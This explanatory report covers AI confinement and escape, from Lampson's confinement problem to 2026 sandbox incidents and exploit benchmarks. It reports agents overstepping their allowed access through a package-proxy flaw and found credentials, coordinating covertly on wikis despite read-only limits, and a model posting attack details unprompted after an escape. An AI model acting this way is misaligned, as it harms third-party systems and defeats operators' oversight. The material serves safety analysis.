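# Can a confined AI get out through security flaws in other systems?

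## What does it mean to confine an AI?

Confining an AI means limiting what it can read, run, send and reach, so that it affects only what its operator intends. One operator might let a model only answer questions. Another might let it write and run programs, but only on a computer with no internet connection. Operators confine AIs partly to prevent ordinary accidents, such as an AI-written program deleting the wrong files. Developers also test their models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, and need to keep those tests from doing damage.

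An AI escapes when it gains access or causes effects that its confinement should have prevented. It can do this without copying itself to another machine. For example, a model escapes if it reads a file on a server it had no permission to reach.

### The confinement problem

Computer scientists studied how to confine ordinary programs long before any AI needed confining. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how someone can run a program without letting it pass information to anyone except the person who called it. Suppose a company runs its payroll through tax software it did not write. The software needs access to the salaries to calculate the tax. A mistake in the tax would show up in the figures, but if the software secretly sent the salaries to its author, there would generally be no sign of it.

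Lampson listed the ways he could think of for a program to leak data. The program can save the data in a file that its author can open later, or send the author a message. Less obviously, if the author receives a copy of the bill, the program can encode information in the amount it charges. It can also vary how hard the computer works, so that a second program watching the machine's speed can read the pattern as a signal. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel, meaning one not intended to carry information at all.

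The simplest way to confine a program is total isolation, which forbids it to call any other program. Lampson judged this "quite impractical" because the program could not even call the supervisor, the part of the system that handles files and shares out the machine (an operating system does this today). He proposed a looser rule, transitivity, which lets a confined program call another program if that program is also confined or if the customer trusts it. Trusting a program means believing that it will not leak the data or help the confined program to leak it. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it. Lampson thought that someone could write a supervisor that deserved this trust, but he doubted that there was any rigorous way to find every channel for leaks in a system of even moderate complexity.

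Transitivity still describes a confined AI's situation fairly well, but it has a weakness. Trusting a program means relying on its author's skill as well as their honesty. A helper program written in good faith but with a security flaw may still let the confined program control it.

### From confinement to "boxing"

Lampson worried about information getting out. Writers on AI, who often called the idea "boxing", also worried about what an AI might do or cause outside the box. The best-known early case tested persuasion more than computer security. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, twice played an AI in a private text chat, while a volunteer played a gatekeeper determined not to release it. He persuaded gatekeepers to let him out, though he called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing* lists later role-plays, 26 of them by Justin Corwin, and not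 all ended in release.

Roman Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, defined an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposed a protocol that might at least delay the harm from a superintelligent machine. He credits the problem to Lampson in a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, and thinks it unlikely that anyone can confine an AI securely for long. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), examined the "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

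In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) brought the discussion closest to practical computer security. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability across most mental tasks.) They asked what a container for testing such a system would need, and observed that the container's safety depends on the security of whatever software the AI interacts with. "Heavy" protections, such as letting the AI answer only a few multiple-choice questions, may be very secure but make the system hard to use or study, so the researchers expected developers to choose lighter ones. Their *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) treated boxing, containment and confinement as the same thing, and described it as a tool for testing AI rather than a long-term solution.

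Slides on MIRI's 2016 paper *The AGI Containment Problem* predicted, largely correctly, that experiments would run on network-connected computers "so developers can get work done", and that the likely compromise would be routers that limit where the AI's messages can go.

### A modern set-up, from the inside out

A language model only produces text. It can act only through software that finds requests in that text, such as "run this command", carries them out and returns the results. An agent is a model connected to such software and left to work through many steps.

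The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while the model itself usually runs elsewhere. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a typical arrangement in which the testing software, called Inspect, sits outside the sandbox and sends commands into it at the model's request. Because the sandbox holds the model's work and not the model's own files, an agent can break out without those files being moved. The sandbox's restrictions also may not cover every tool the agent uses. AISI's *Sandboxing*, the manual for the same software, points out that cutting a sandbox off from the network does not affect a web-search tool that runs outside it.

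The two common kinds of sandbox are containers and virtual machines. A container isolates a set of programs but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host computer. A virtual machine has its own operating system, and software called a hypervisor separates it from the host. Virtual machines start more slowly but are generally harder to break out of, and operators sometimes run containers inside them.

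The sandbox sits inside the operator's own network. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described its research network in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026. Each training or testing run got its own container, in which an agent could typically type commands, run Python programs, use a browser and install software. OpenAI managed the network boundary separately from the container. Such boundary controls are called network isolation, and they determine which other systems a sandbox can reach, directly or indirectly. Outbound access is the ability to send traffic out of the sandbox. Many operators restrict it with an allowlist, which is a list of permitted destinations, and block everything else. For instance, the sandbox for Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code sends all internet traffic through a separate program that checks each destination and asks the user about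 new ones.

An agent that writes software needs packages, ready-made pieces of code that programmers download from public collections on the internet. OpenAI did not want its containers to contact those collections directly, so it ran a package proxy, an internal service that fetches and stores packages for them. The proxy was Artifactory, a product of the company JFrog. Some runs also had a web cache, which gave them internet content under centrally set rules. These services sat between the containers and the internet.

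A sandbox may have "no internet access" and still be connected to a system that is online. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI (2026) explains that the test environment in the July incident gave the models no *direct* internet access, but that Artifactory had access for the limited purpose of downloading packages. That made an indirect path possible, meaning a route to a forbidden destination through a permitted system that can reach it. In Lampson's terms, Artifactory was a program that the operator trusted and had not fully confined.

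None of this was obviously careless, since agents need packages and a proxy exposes less than an open connection. There is also strong pressure to give agents more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering article, reports that the company now routinely gives its model enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright a year earlier.

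### Three ways out

A confined AI might persuade a person to release it. This route, which Yudkowsky's role-plays explored, doesn't depend on flaws in the technical security.

It might instead break the sandbox itself, by using a flaw in the container software, the kernel or the hypervisor. Such flaws do turn up. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database in 2017 and found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical one within the previous two years. AISI has since built a test of whether agents can get out of containers, which it introduced in *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*

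The AI might also leave the sandbox intact and exploit flaws in the systems that the sandbox is allowed to contact. It sends a permitted kind of message to a permitted address, and the receiving system mishandles the message and does something its owner never allowed. This can work even if nobody is deceived and the sandbox itself has no flaws. This route is the subject of this report, and it strengthens the argument that an AI with very few permitted actions might still affect systems far beyond its sandbox. Yudkowsky noticed the route in 2002 but excluded it from his AI-box experiment because he wanted to test only persuasion. Under his rules, the AI did not win by obtaining "input-only" internet access, meaning the ability to request web pages, even though he thought that a real AI could obviously use it to escape.

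Breaking out of the sandbox is relevant to this question when it is a first step towards attacking other systems. An agent that escapes its container gains access to the machine around it, and from there it may be able to reach more of the operator's services or attack them more freely. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, one agent took full control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to reach the internet, but the outbound controls stopped it. It then got past those controls through Artifactory.

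### Whose system is it?

An outside system is any system beyond the AI's own sandbox, and it matters who runs it. Some are supporting services that the operator runs because the agent needs them for its work, such as the package proxy, the web cache, and the gateway that passes the agent's requests to a language model. Even a tightly closed sandbox usually stays connected to one or two of these services. When AISI tested how much an agent could learn about its surroundings, it at first blocked all external traffic but left open the internal proxies that connected the agent to language models.

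The remaining systems belong to third parties. In the July incident, these included Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, and a customer's application hosted by the cloud company Modal. An operator can't repair, monitor or switch off these systems as it can its own, and their owners may not know that the AI exists and haven't agreed to take part in any test.

An agent also tends to encounter the two kinds at different points in an escape. It can reach a supporting service from the start because the operator put it there, but it can usually reach a third party's system only if the operator has allowed outbound access or the agent has already found some.

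### What counts as a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not allow. For example, a front-door lock might open without a key if someone lifts the handle while pushing, even though the owner locked it properly. Babcock and colleagues pointed to the video game *Super Mario*, in which players have found bugs that let them skip levels and even run their own code. They argued that an AI learning the game by trial and error has no reason to regard such a bug as cheating, because to the AI it is just part of how its world works.

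When a software maker learns of a vulnerability, it can publish a fix that protects every customer who installs it. A vulnerability that the maker doesn't yet know about, and that has no fix, is called a zero-day, after the number of days the maker has had to deal with it. OpenAI said that the flaw its agents used in Artifactory was a zero-day. Older flaws also cause plenty of harm when the maker has published a fix but customers haven't installed it.

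In a misconfiguration, the software works as designed but a wrong setting leaves it open. The mistake can be very small. By default, Inspect writes a settings file that cuts the sandbox off from the network. A custom file replaces the default entirely, and according to AISI's manual, the sandbox will be online unless the new file repeats one particular line. An agent can open a web page from an online sandbox without attacking anything, and it may have no way to know that its operator thought the sandbox was sealed.

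Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens by which a system recognises its users. An exposed credential is one that its owner has left where others can find it. Anyone who finds it can then get in, even though the system is working as designed. According to OpenAI, one of its agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a single public dataset. Operators can also leave their own credentials inside the sandbox, and the remedy is to keep them out. In a passage from its containment article that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic reasons that no user, attacker or model can steal credentials from a sandbox that never held them.

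The differences between these flaws matter because different people have to fix each one. Only the maker of the software can properly fix a vulnerability, and only after learning of it. The operator can correct a wrong setting in a minute, once somebody notices it. An exposed credential stays dangerous until its owner or the service that issued it cancels it, so the AI's operator can't cancel a stranger's password.

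## Why might an AI with few permitted actions still reach further?

An operator who confines an AI usually starts by deciding what it may do: search the web, open a page, install a package. Such a list describes the messages that the AI can send, but not what happens when they arrive. The argument that a short list can't guarantee confinement starts from that gap:

1. The system that receives an output, not the AI that sends it, determines what the output does.
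2. Complex systems contain flaws that nobody knows about yet.
3. A capable AI can find some of those flaws.
4. It can use them through the actions it already has.
5. It has some reason to do so.

Therefore a short list of permitted actions does not put a limit on the AI's effects.

An operator can't tell from the list of permitted actions alone how far an AI's effects can go. This isn't a prediction that any particular AI will get out.

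### What has to be true

The system that receives an AI's request determines what the request does. Given the same line of text, one website returns a page, another also adds the text to a public list of recent searches, and a third has a bug and crashes. An operator who puts "search" on the list of permitted actions is recording an expectation about how the search engine will behave. This is true of nearly every useful arrangement, because the receiver only has to do something with the content. An AI whose answers went into an archive that nobody opened would be an exception, but nobody would have a reason to run it.

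Complex systems have unknown flaws, as did Artifactory, the package proxy in OpenAI's July incident. But a confined AI can use a flaw to reach further only if the flaw is in the part of a system that handles the AI's messages. A bug in a search engine's billing page is no use to an AI that can only send search queries. The flaw must also give the AI new access, and many bugs don't, because they only crash a program or display the wrong date. An old flaw that the operator forgot to repair works just as well as an unknown one.

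Finding a flaw takes skill and information. Human researchers read a program's code, experiment with a running copy, or look up what others have published. The premise is easier to satisfy because it requires only that the AI can find *some* flaws, and an attacker needs just one that the defender has missed. How well current models can do this has to be measured.

The fourth premise is the most demanding, because the AI must be able to trigger the flaw using only the actions it is permitted. An AI that can send only short queries can't exploit a flaw that only an uploaded file can trigger, even if it knows about the flaw. But the AI may only need to exploit a flaw once. If it takes control of a service that is allowed to contact the internet, it can then do whatever that service can do, including things that aren't on the operator's original list of permitted actions.

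An AI may reach further because a forbidden route gives a better result on its task. It does not have to want freedom or dislike its operator. Training can even give it a reason without any planning on its part, as OpenAI's researchers pointed out in 2021 when they first let a language model browse the web. The evidence on what motivated the models of 2026 is a separate matter.

### WebGPT and its two outside actions

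In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to look up answers on the live web. They wanted more accurate answers, with quotations people could check.

The model browsed the web through text. At each step it received a written summary of its situation, including the question and the text of the current page, and had to reply with one command. It could send a query to Microsoft's search engine Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, save a quotation, or stop browsing. The software ignored any other reply but still counted it towards the maximum number of actions, which was 100 in the tests. The summary was the model's only memory of earlier steps.

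These few actions were enough for useful work. In 56% of comparisons, human judges preferred the best model's answers to those of the people who had demonstrated the task.

Only two of the commands, sending a query and following an existing link, interacted with the outside world. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that even these could have side effects. Based on its experience with GPT-3, it judged the model nowhere near capable enough to exploit those side effects dangerously. It also said that the risks would grow as models became more capable and that it was working on internal safeguards.

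Nakano and colleagues wrote that if their model had been able to fill in forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source and then cited it. Even without a human demonstration, reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, would probably have reinforced the trick once the model found it by chance. The browser offered no forms, so the model could not do this directly. But the researchers warned, citing Max Harms's novel *Crystal Society*, that "a capable enough system could escalate these privileges", meaning it could turn limited access into wider access. They thought that developers should have to offer stronger proof of safety for web access as models improve, even during training. They also suggested tripwire tests to help detect early on if a model is exploiting its access.

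Nakano and colleagues judged the risk from WebGPT to be very low because its short list of permitted actions kept it from directly doing things such as editing Wikipedia. They added that WebGPT seemed far too weak to get around the list. That reasoning was sensible in 2021, but it would not apply to a much stronger model with the same two commands because, by their own account, such a model might get around the list.

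### Why "read-only" is a convention

Following a link seems harmless because it normally just asks for a page. Every web request is labeled with its type, and this type is called GET. A POST request instead sends data, such as a completed form. According to MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, a type of request is "safe" if it leads to a read-only operation, and GET is one of the safe types. A model that can follow links but not submit forms is, in effect, limited to safe requests.

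But the label only indicates what the sender expects. The website's own program determines what happens, and according to MDN, that program is responsible for following the rule because the web server can't enforce it. If a programmer builds the "delete" control on a page as an ordinary link, anything that follows the link will delete the item, including a search engine that is only collecting pages. Such mistakes are common. Some browsers used to fetch links in advance to save time, and people found that they had been logged out or had lost files without clicking on anything.

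An early version of the web's standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *9.1.1 Safe Methods*, describes read-only requests as a "convention" and says that nobody can ensure that a server produces no side effects. The convention mainly settles who is to blame, since users can't be held accountable for side effects they did not ask for. This works well among honest parties, but it offers little protection against a sender that looks for websites where the convention fails.

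Even a website that follows the rule usually changes slightly with each visit, because it keeps logs and statistics. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes a case at Vanderbilt University in which agents that researchers believe belonged to OpenAI requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. The university's public statistics page recorded what they had sent, including one person's access key and the agents' queries for crime data.

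By then OpenAI was using a similar restriction with far stronger models. According to a Reuters story that Euronext carried in September 2026, the company gave agents demanding research questions and let them scan the web for answers, but not post anything. The agents still left messages for one another by exploiting quirks in older wikis and other sites that accepted edits in non-standard ways. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by agents on one largely dormant German programming wiki. *OpenAI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026) concluded that the episode exposed gaps in "read-only internet controls".

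OpenAI confirmed the German case, but the full extent is less certain. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by 10 September, though nobody had independently confirmed much of it. Most of the finds consisted of only a few posts. Leaving notes on a wiki is much less serious than taking over a computer, but it was still an effect the operator had meant to prevent, and the agents produced it through access that was supposed to be read-only.

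### Was the restriction worth having?

WebGPT also set off a dispute on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. The main participants agreed that GPT-3 was too weak to do serious harm with a browser, but disagreed about whether keeping AIs off the web does much good in general.

The critics objected less to WebGPT itself than to training models on the live internet, as its developers had done. Actions there can have permanent effects, and supervision is difficult. The critics expected such training to reward models for acting on the world, and expected other developers to copy it. They accepted that confinement is expensive, but thought that a leading AI company ought to pay for it. They also saw some value in partial restrictions, because an AI with less access finds it harder to learn how the outside world works or how to manipulate the people in it.

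One of the project's leaders replied that a more capable AI needs less access to cause harm, and that only very severe restrictions would therefore add much safety, while making research much more costly. The leader also argued that letting a weak model browse would expose problems while little was at stake and give the company practice in dealing with them. The leader did see a need for careful thought before training models on tasks that *require* them to change the outside world.

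A researcher who had advised the team went further, arguing that an AI clever enough to be dangerous with web access would very probably be dangerous without it. Relying on confinement would therefore leave a developer in an unstable position, where one leak could be catastrophic. The adviser thought it better to give a less intelligent model more access than to give a more intelligent model less access, and better still to build AIs that would do no harm even if they had the chance. The adviser wanted several layers of protection, but thought that a ban on browsing was a weak one and that careful security in the details of training would achieve more.

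Both sides in effect relied on the argument above, since they agreed that a capable AI could do a lot with a little access. The critics concluded that developers should restrict access much further, and one of them argued that the harm to research was no excuse for not doing so. The defenders concluded that restrictions are unreliable.

The value of restrictions depends largely on whether there will be a period in which AIs can cause serious damage but can't yet break out of a well-built sandbox. If that period lasts for years, good restrictions would prevent real harm during it, and the habits developers formed with weaker models would matter. The project leader raised this possibility but did not find it persuasive. The adviser also doubted that restrictions would help much, because the main danger comes from models becoming more intelligent.

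The German wiki episode supports part of the defenders' case, because web access brought out unwanted behaviour at a time when that behaviour did little damage. But people can learn only from failures they hear about, and Nolan reports that OpenAI confirmed this one only after Reuters published the story.

### How the chances add up

Many sandboxes can reach more than one service, and each additional one is another chance for something to be wrong. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each service has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that the AI could use, and that the chances are independent, so that learning about one service reveals nothing about the others. Each service then has a 98% chance of having no such flaw. The chance that *n* services all have none is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one has a usable flaw is:

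1 − (1 − 0.02)^n

With a 2% chance for each service, the combined chance is about 18% for 10 services, passes 50% at 35, and reaches about 64% for 50. An operator can lower it by cutting the number of services or by making each one safer. If the chance for each service fell to 0.2%, the combined chance for 50 services would fall to about 10%.

The 2% is invented, and real services are not independent. One reason is that they share software. Imagine that the services come in groups of ten and that each group runs the same vulnerable or sound piece of code. Fifty services then amount to only five separate chances. Another reason is that the same AI examines all of them, so its skill affects every chance at once. Imagine that the operator doesn't know whether a new model is strong enough to use a flaw in 4% of services or too weak to use any, and considers the two equally likely. The average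 is still 2% per service, but the totals change:

| Assumption | 10 services | 50 services |
|---|---|---|
| All chances independent | 18% | 64% |
| Groups of ten share the same code | 2% | 10% |
| AI equally likely to be strong (4%) or weak (0%) | 17% | 44% |

Both changes lower the chance that there is any opening, but they also make a bad outcome worse. With shared code, one flaw opens ten services at once. With a strong AI, the chance of an opening among 50 services is 87%, and an operator who had tested the arrangement only with a weak AI would have had no warning.

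The formula can also understate the risk because it assumes that the services are independent and their number is fixed. An AI that takes over one service may be able to reach others through it. A flaw in a package proxy with internet access also matters far more than a flaw in a service that only reports the time. Finally, the sum gives the chance that a usable flaw exists, which is higher than the chance that an AI looks for it and gets out.

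### Prisons hold clever people

Most prisoners stay inside, even though they may be cleverer than their guards and often outnumber them. A cage doesn't need to be intelligent to work. An AI's guards could also be machines, and engineers could test each part of the cage before relying on it. A participant on LessWrong made this case, and another replied that the fair comparison is with the first prison ever built, because nobody has experience of holding such a prisoner. The first participant answered that a box for AI would be nothing like a first prison.

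The comparison between a confined AI and a prisoner has weaknesses. A loose bar affects only one cell, but a flaw in popular software exists on every machine that runs the same version. A prisoner also gets few attempts, and guards notice and punish failures. An operator may run many copies of an AI at once, and a failed attempt by one copy can look like an ordinary error.

Prisons don't rely on a short list of permitted actions. Staff search cells, read letters and count heads, and the police pursue anyone who escapes. Even so, some prisoners arrange crimes through phone calls and visits, which are permitted ways to communicate with people outside. Prisons are good evidence that confinement can work when guards keep watch and several protections back each other up, but they don't show that an AI's operator can rely on a list of permitted actions without monitoring.

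### An attack needs feedback

Programs rarely work the first time, so a human attacker sends something, studies the reply and adjusts the next attempt. An AI that never saw a reply would have to get every step right without knowing how the last one went, so a complicated attack would probably fail.

This objection is strong for some arrangements. An AI that only writes answers and never sees what happens to them has almost nothing to learn from. WebGPT was partly in this position, since it could not run programs and kept no memory between steps beyond its summary. But it saw the pages it requested, because browsing would have been useless otherwise. Almost any tool worth giving to an AI returns something, even if only an error message. If the software it is studying is publicly available, an agent that can run programs can also experiment on a copy inside its own sandbox.

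Agents can also learn from each other's failures. The chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, investigated the July incident with two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models. In their report, published by Redwood, they described agents using an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face over several days, which left the agents time to fail and try again.

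Making many attempts can partly make up for a lack of feedback. If a blind attempt works one time in a thousand, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. But if every attempt relies on the same wrong guess about the target, more attempts don't improve the odds.

### Flaws are finite

A program has a finite number of lines, so it can have only a finite number of flaws, and each good repair leaves one fewer. If people changed the program only to make such repairs, they could in principle remove every flaw with patient work.

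Software makers keep adding features, which bring new flaws, and repairs protect only the customers who install them. It is also very hard to know when a program has no flaws left. A mathematical proof can show that a program does what its specification requires, but people can make mistakes in the specification or in their assumptions about the machine that runs it. Confinement depends on whether the systems an AI can reach have any usable flaw today, and they may have one even if the total number of flaws is falling.

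Exposed access keys can let an AI use other systems even when their software has no flaws. Nolan reports that Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer who traced the agents' activity, found that they were searching the open web for such keys. The agents used the keys to collect data from an FBI crime-statistics site. The researchers stressed that the agents had not broken into a private database. The statistics were public, and the agents had only got around limits on automated use.

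The objection is strongest for small systems. Nobody can remove every flaw from a search engine, but an operator can place a much simpler program between it and the AI. If the program is short enough for people to check line by line and passes on only plain requests in a fixed format, the AI has fewer ways to reach a flaw in the search engine. Whether defenders with AI tools can repair larger systems faster than attackers with similar tools can exploit them will depend on how both develop.

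### A narrow channel carries little

A message has to be long enough to hold the instructions it is meant to deliver. Suppose an AI can only choose one of four answers to each question. Each choice carries two bits of information, equivalent to two yes-or-no decisions. If the receiving program handles each answer separately, the operator can test all four in advance, so the AI can't hide an unexpected instruction in them.

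By contrast, a search box that accepts 100 characters from a set of 64 allows about 4 × 10^180 different queries, because each character carries 6 bits and the whole query carries 600. No one could test more than a tiny fraction of them. WebGPT had only a few kinds of action, but it could send an enormous number of different messages, as could the read-only agents of 2026. Nolan notes that the agents active on these sites had permission to use the web and did not need to break out of a sandbox first.

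A truly narrow channel therefore defeats the argument, at least for software flaws. It makes the fourth premise false, because the operator has already tried every message the AI can send. The operator still has to keep the receiver simple. If a program joins many answers together and treats them as one long message, the channel widens with every answer. Ten four-way choices already allow about a million combinations. A person who reads the answers might also act on a bad one, but the harm would then come from that person's decision, not from a security flaw.

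Restrictions this heavy make an AI less useful. Babcock and colleagues expected developers to avoid them. Agents that write software could not work under such restrictions because they have to send commands, files and package requests, any of which can be far longer than a search query.

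## Can today's AI systems find and use such flaws?

An agent that can send commands, files and package requests can deliver an attack if it has the skill to devise one. That skill involves at least four abilities, and a model can be good at some and poor at others.

Using a known flaw means building an attack that works on a particular machine from a weakness somebody has already described. Noticing a misconfiguration, such as a control panel that anyone can open, depends more on searching thoroughly than on understanding software deeply. Finding a new flaw means discovering one that nobody has reported. Chaining means combining several flaws, each of which gives a little more access, to get into something that no single flaw would open.

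An operator who installs every update and checks every setting removes most known flaws and misconfigurations, so the main remaining risk is a model that can find new flaws.

### A sandbox inside a sandbox

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether a model can escape from a container. Each container runs inside a virtual machine with no known flaws, so a model that escapes the container is still separated from the computer running the test. The testing software runs outside both. A file in the virtual machine, outside the container, holds a secret code, and the model succeeds if it reports the code. The containers had an internet connection, so the benchmark does not test network isolation.

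Each of the 18 scenarios contains a deliberate weakness of a kind that security researchers had already documented, either a misconfiguration or a known software flaw. Four of the weaknesses are in the orchestration layer, the software that manages containers across a group of machines. Eight are in the runtime layer, which creates and runs each container, and six are in the kernel. The model was told that it was in a container and that its task was to get out, but not what the weakness was.

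An expert rated each scenario from 1 to 5 by how long a professional with experience of container escapes would need, and two others checked the ratings. In the original tests, published in March 2026, each model had five attempts at every scenario. The large models did well at levels 1 and 2, which a professional could finish in under half an hour. Many of these scenarios involve mistakes that developers really make, such as giving a container far more privileges than it needs. OpenAI's model o1 had already exploited a similar mistake in 2024. During a hacking exercise, it found that a wrong setting had exposed the host computer's container controls, and used them to read protected files.

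At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. No model succeeded at level 4 or 5. Across all levels, GPT-5 succeeded in half of its attempts and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27%. Many attempts cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to make many of them.

Marchand and colleagues also tested the models after telling them what the weakness was. With a small budget for working on the problem, both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 did much better with this hint, which suggests that much of the early difficulty was in finding the weakness. With a larger budget, the hint roughly doubled Opus's success on hard scenarios but made little difference to GPT-5. Even without the hint, the models only had to recognise a documented weakness, which is easier than discovering a new one.

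The benchmark soon became too easy. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April, solved every scenario at least once in five attempts. Marchand and colleagues added a note that it "saturates" the benchmark, meaning that the results can no longer distinguish the model from a stronger one. The model still failed in 14 of roughly 90 runs, each time because it had crashed the sandbox during an attack. A crash like that would probably draw attention to a real escape attempt.

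The newer models' results are not fully comparable with the March results because the newer models could use 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original limit (a token is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes). But the higher limit can't explain the whole difference, because Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 also had it and failed about a third of their runs.

### From a bug to a break-in

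Turning a bug into an attack requires working out how to make the program do something useful to an attacker, which is often the harder part. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how well AI systems do this. Its 898 tasks use real flaws that software makers have since repaired. Of these tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 193 involve the Linux kernel, and 185 involve V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code.

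The model gets the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to find a way to run code with privileges it should not have, and it proves it has done so by retrieving a secret code. A separate AI reads the record of the attempt to check that the model used the intended flaw. The main score measures how well the model uses flaws that others have already found.

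These were the scores of four of the seven models in May 2026:

| Model | Solved with the intended flaw | Retrieved the code by any flaw | Still solved with standard defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |

Even the best model solved only about 17% of the tasks. The highest possible score is unknown, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours per task, it was still solving new tasks near the end of that time.

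Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with standard defences off, such as the one that shuffles where a program keeps things in memory. When they turned these defences on and repeated the tasks each model had completed, Mythos Preview failed 71% of them and GPT-5.5 failed more than 80%. Old defences still stop most of these attacks, but not all.

The models also ran without their usual misuse filters. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an attack on any task. This result is more reassuring about misuse by the public than about confinement, because developers often switch the filters off when they measure a model's hacking ability, and the sandbox then has to contain the model without them.

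A smaller benchmark, ExploitBench, keeps one of V8's main internal defences on. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model tested could trigger the benchmark's 41 flaws, but that only Mythos Preview gained full control of V8, using 21 of them, when all the models had the same set-up. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Mythos Preview, but ExploitBench's creators verified the results.

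A high score can also come from exploiting very few bugs. Anthropic describes an example in the system card for its model Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In 250 trials, the company gave the model crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to build attacks, with several of the browser's protections missing. Almost every successful attack used the same two bugs. Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models after Anthropic removed those two, so it was not relying on them entirely.

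Developers have released stronger models since May. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the model's cyber capabilities as the strongest of any it had released, level with those of Claude Fable 5.1, a related restricted-filter model. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on ExploitGym and nearly all the card's other cyber tests.

### Attacks with many steps

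An AI that gets into one machine may still have to break into others to reach anything valuable. AISI built simulated company networks, in which an attack has to move from machine to machine, to measure how well models can chain flaws. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and needs 32 steps to take it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

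AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack on "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed the attack on a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results and adds that GPT-5.5 completed the attack on "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

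A model's test scores can go out of date even if its name doesn't change, as happened with the two versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, noted that people who thought the model was only about as good as GPT-5.5 were often looking at tests of the earlier version.

These networks are easier targets than many real ones. They contain deliberate weaknesses, no one is defending them, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The tests also begin after the attacker has got in, so they indicate what might happen once a confined AI controls a machine inside the operator's network, but not how likely it is to gain that control.

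Similar abilities are spreading to models that anyone can download and run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far through "The Last Ones" as Opus 4.5, which came out less than seven months earlier. A full run cost an estimated $46. AISI estimated that downloadable models lag the frontier by four to seven months overall, but cautioned that this does not predict how soon they will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If they do, many organisations with less security expertise than the leading developers will be running models of that strength in their own sandboxes.

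### Told to get out

The best-known escape of early 2026 took place in a test described in the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic put an earlier version of the model in a secured sandbox, and a simulated user told it to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The sandbox was on a system that could reach only a few chosen services. The model used a multi-step attack to gain broad internet access from that system, and the researcher received an unexpected email.

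The model then posted details of its attack, without being asked, on several websites that were hard to find but open to the public, apparently to show that it had succeeded. Anthropic considered this more concerning than the escape.

The test is close to the situation this report examines, because the model turned access to a few services into access to most of the internet. It is good evidence that the model could chain steps against a real restriction. That does not establish that any step used a new flaw, because a multi-step attack can consist entirely of known flaws and wrong settings. The escape was also partial, as the model did not show that it could reach its own files, which were on a different system with stronger protection, or any of Anthropic's internal services.

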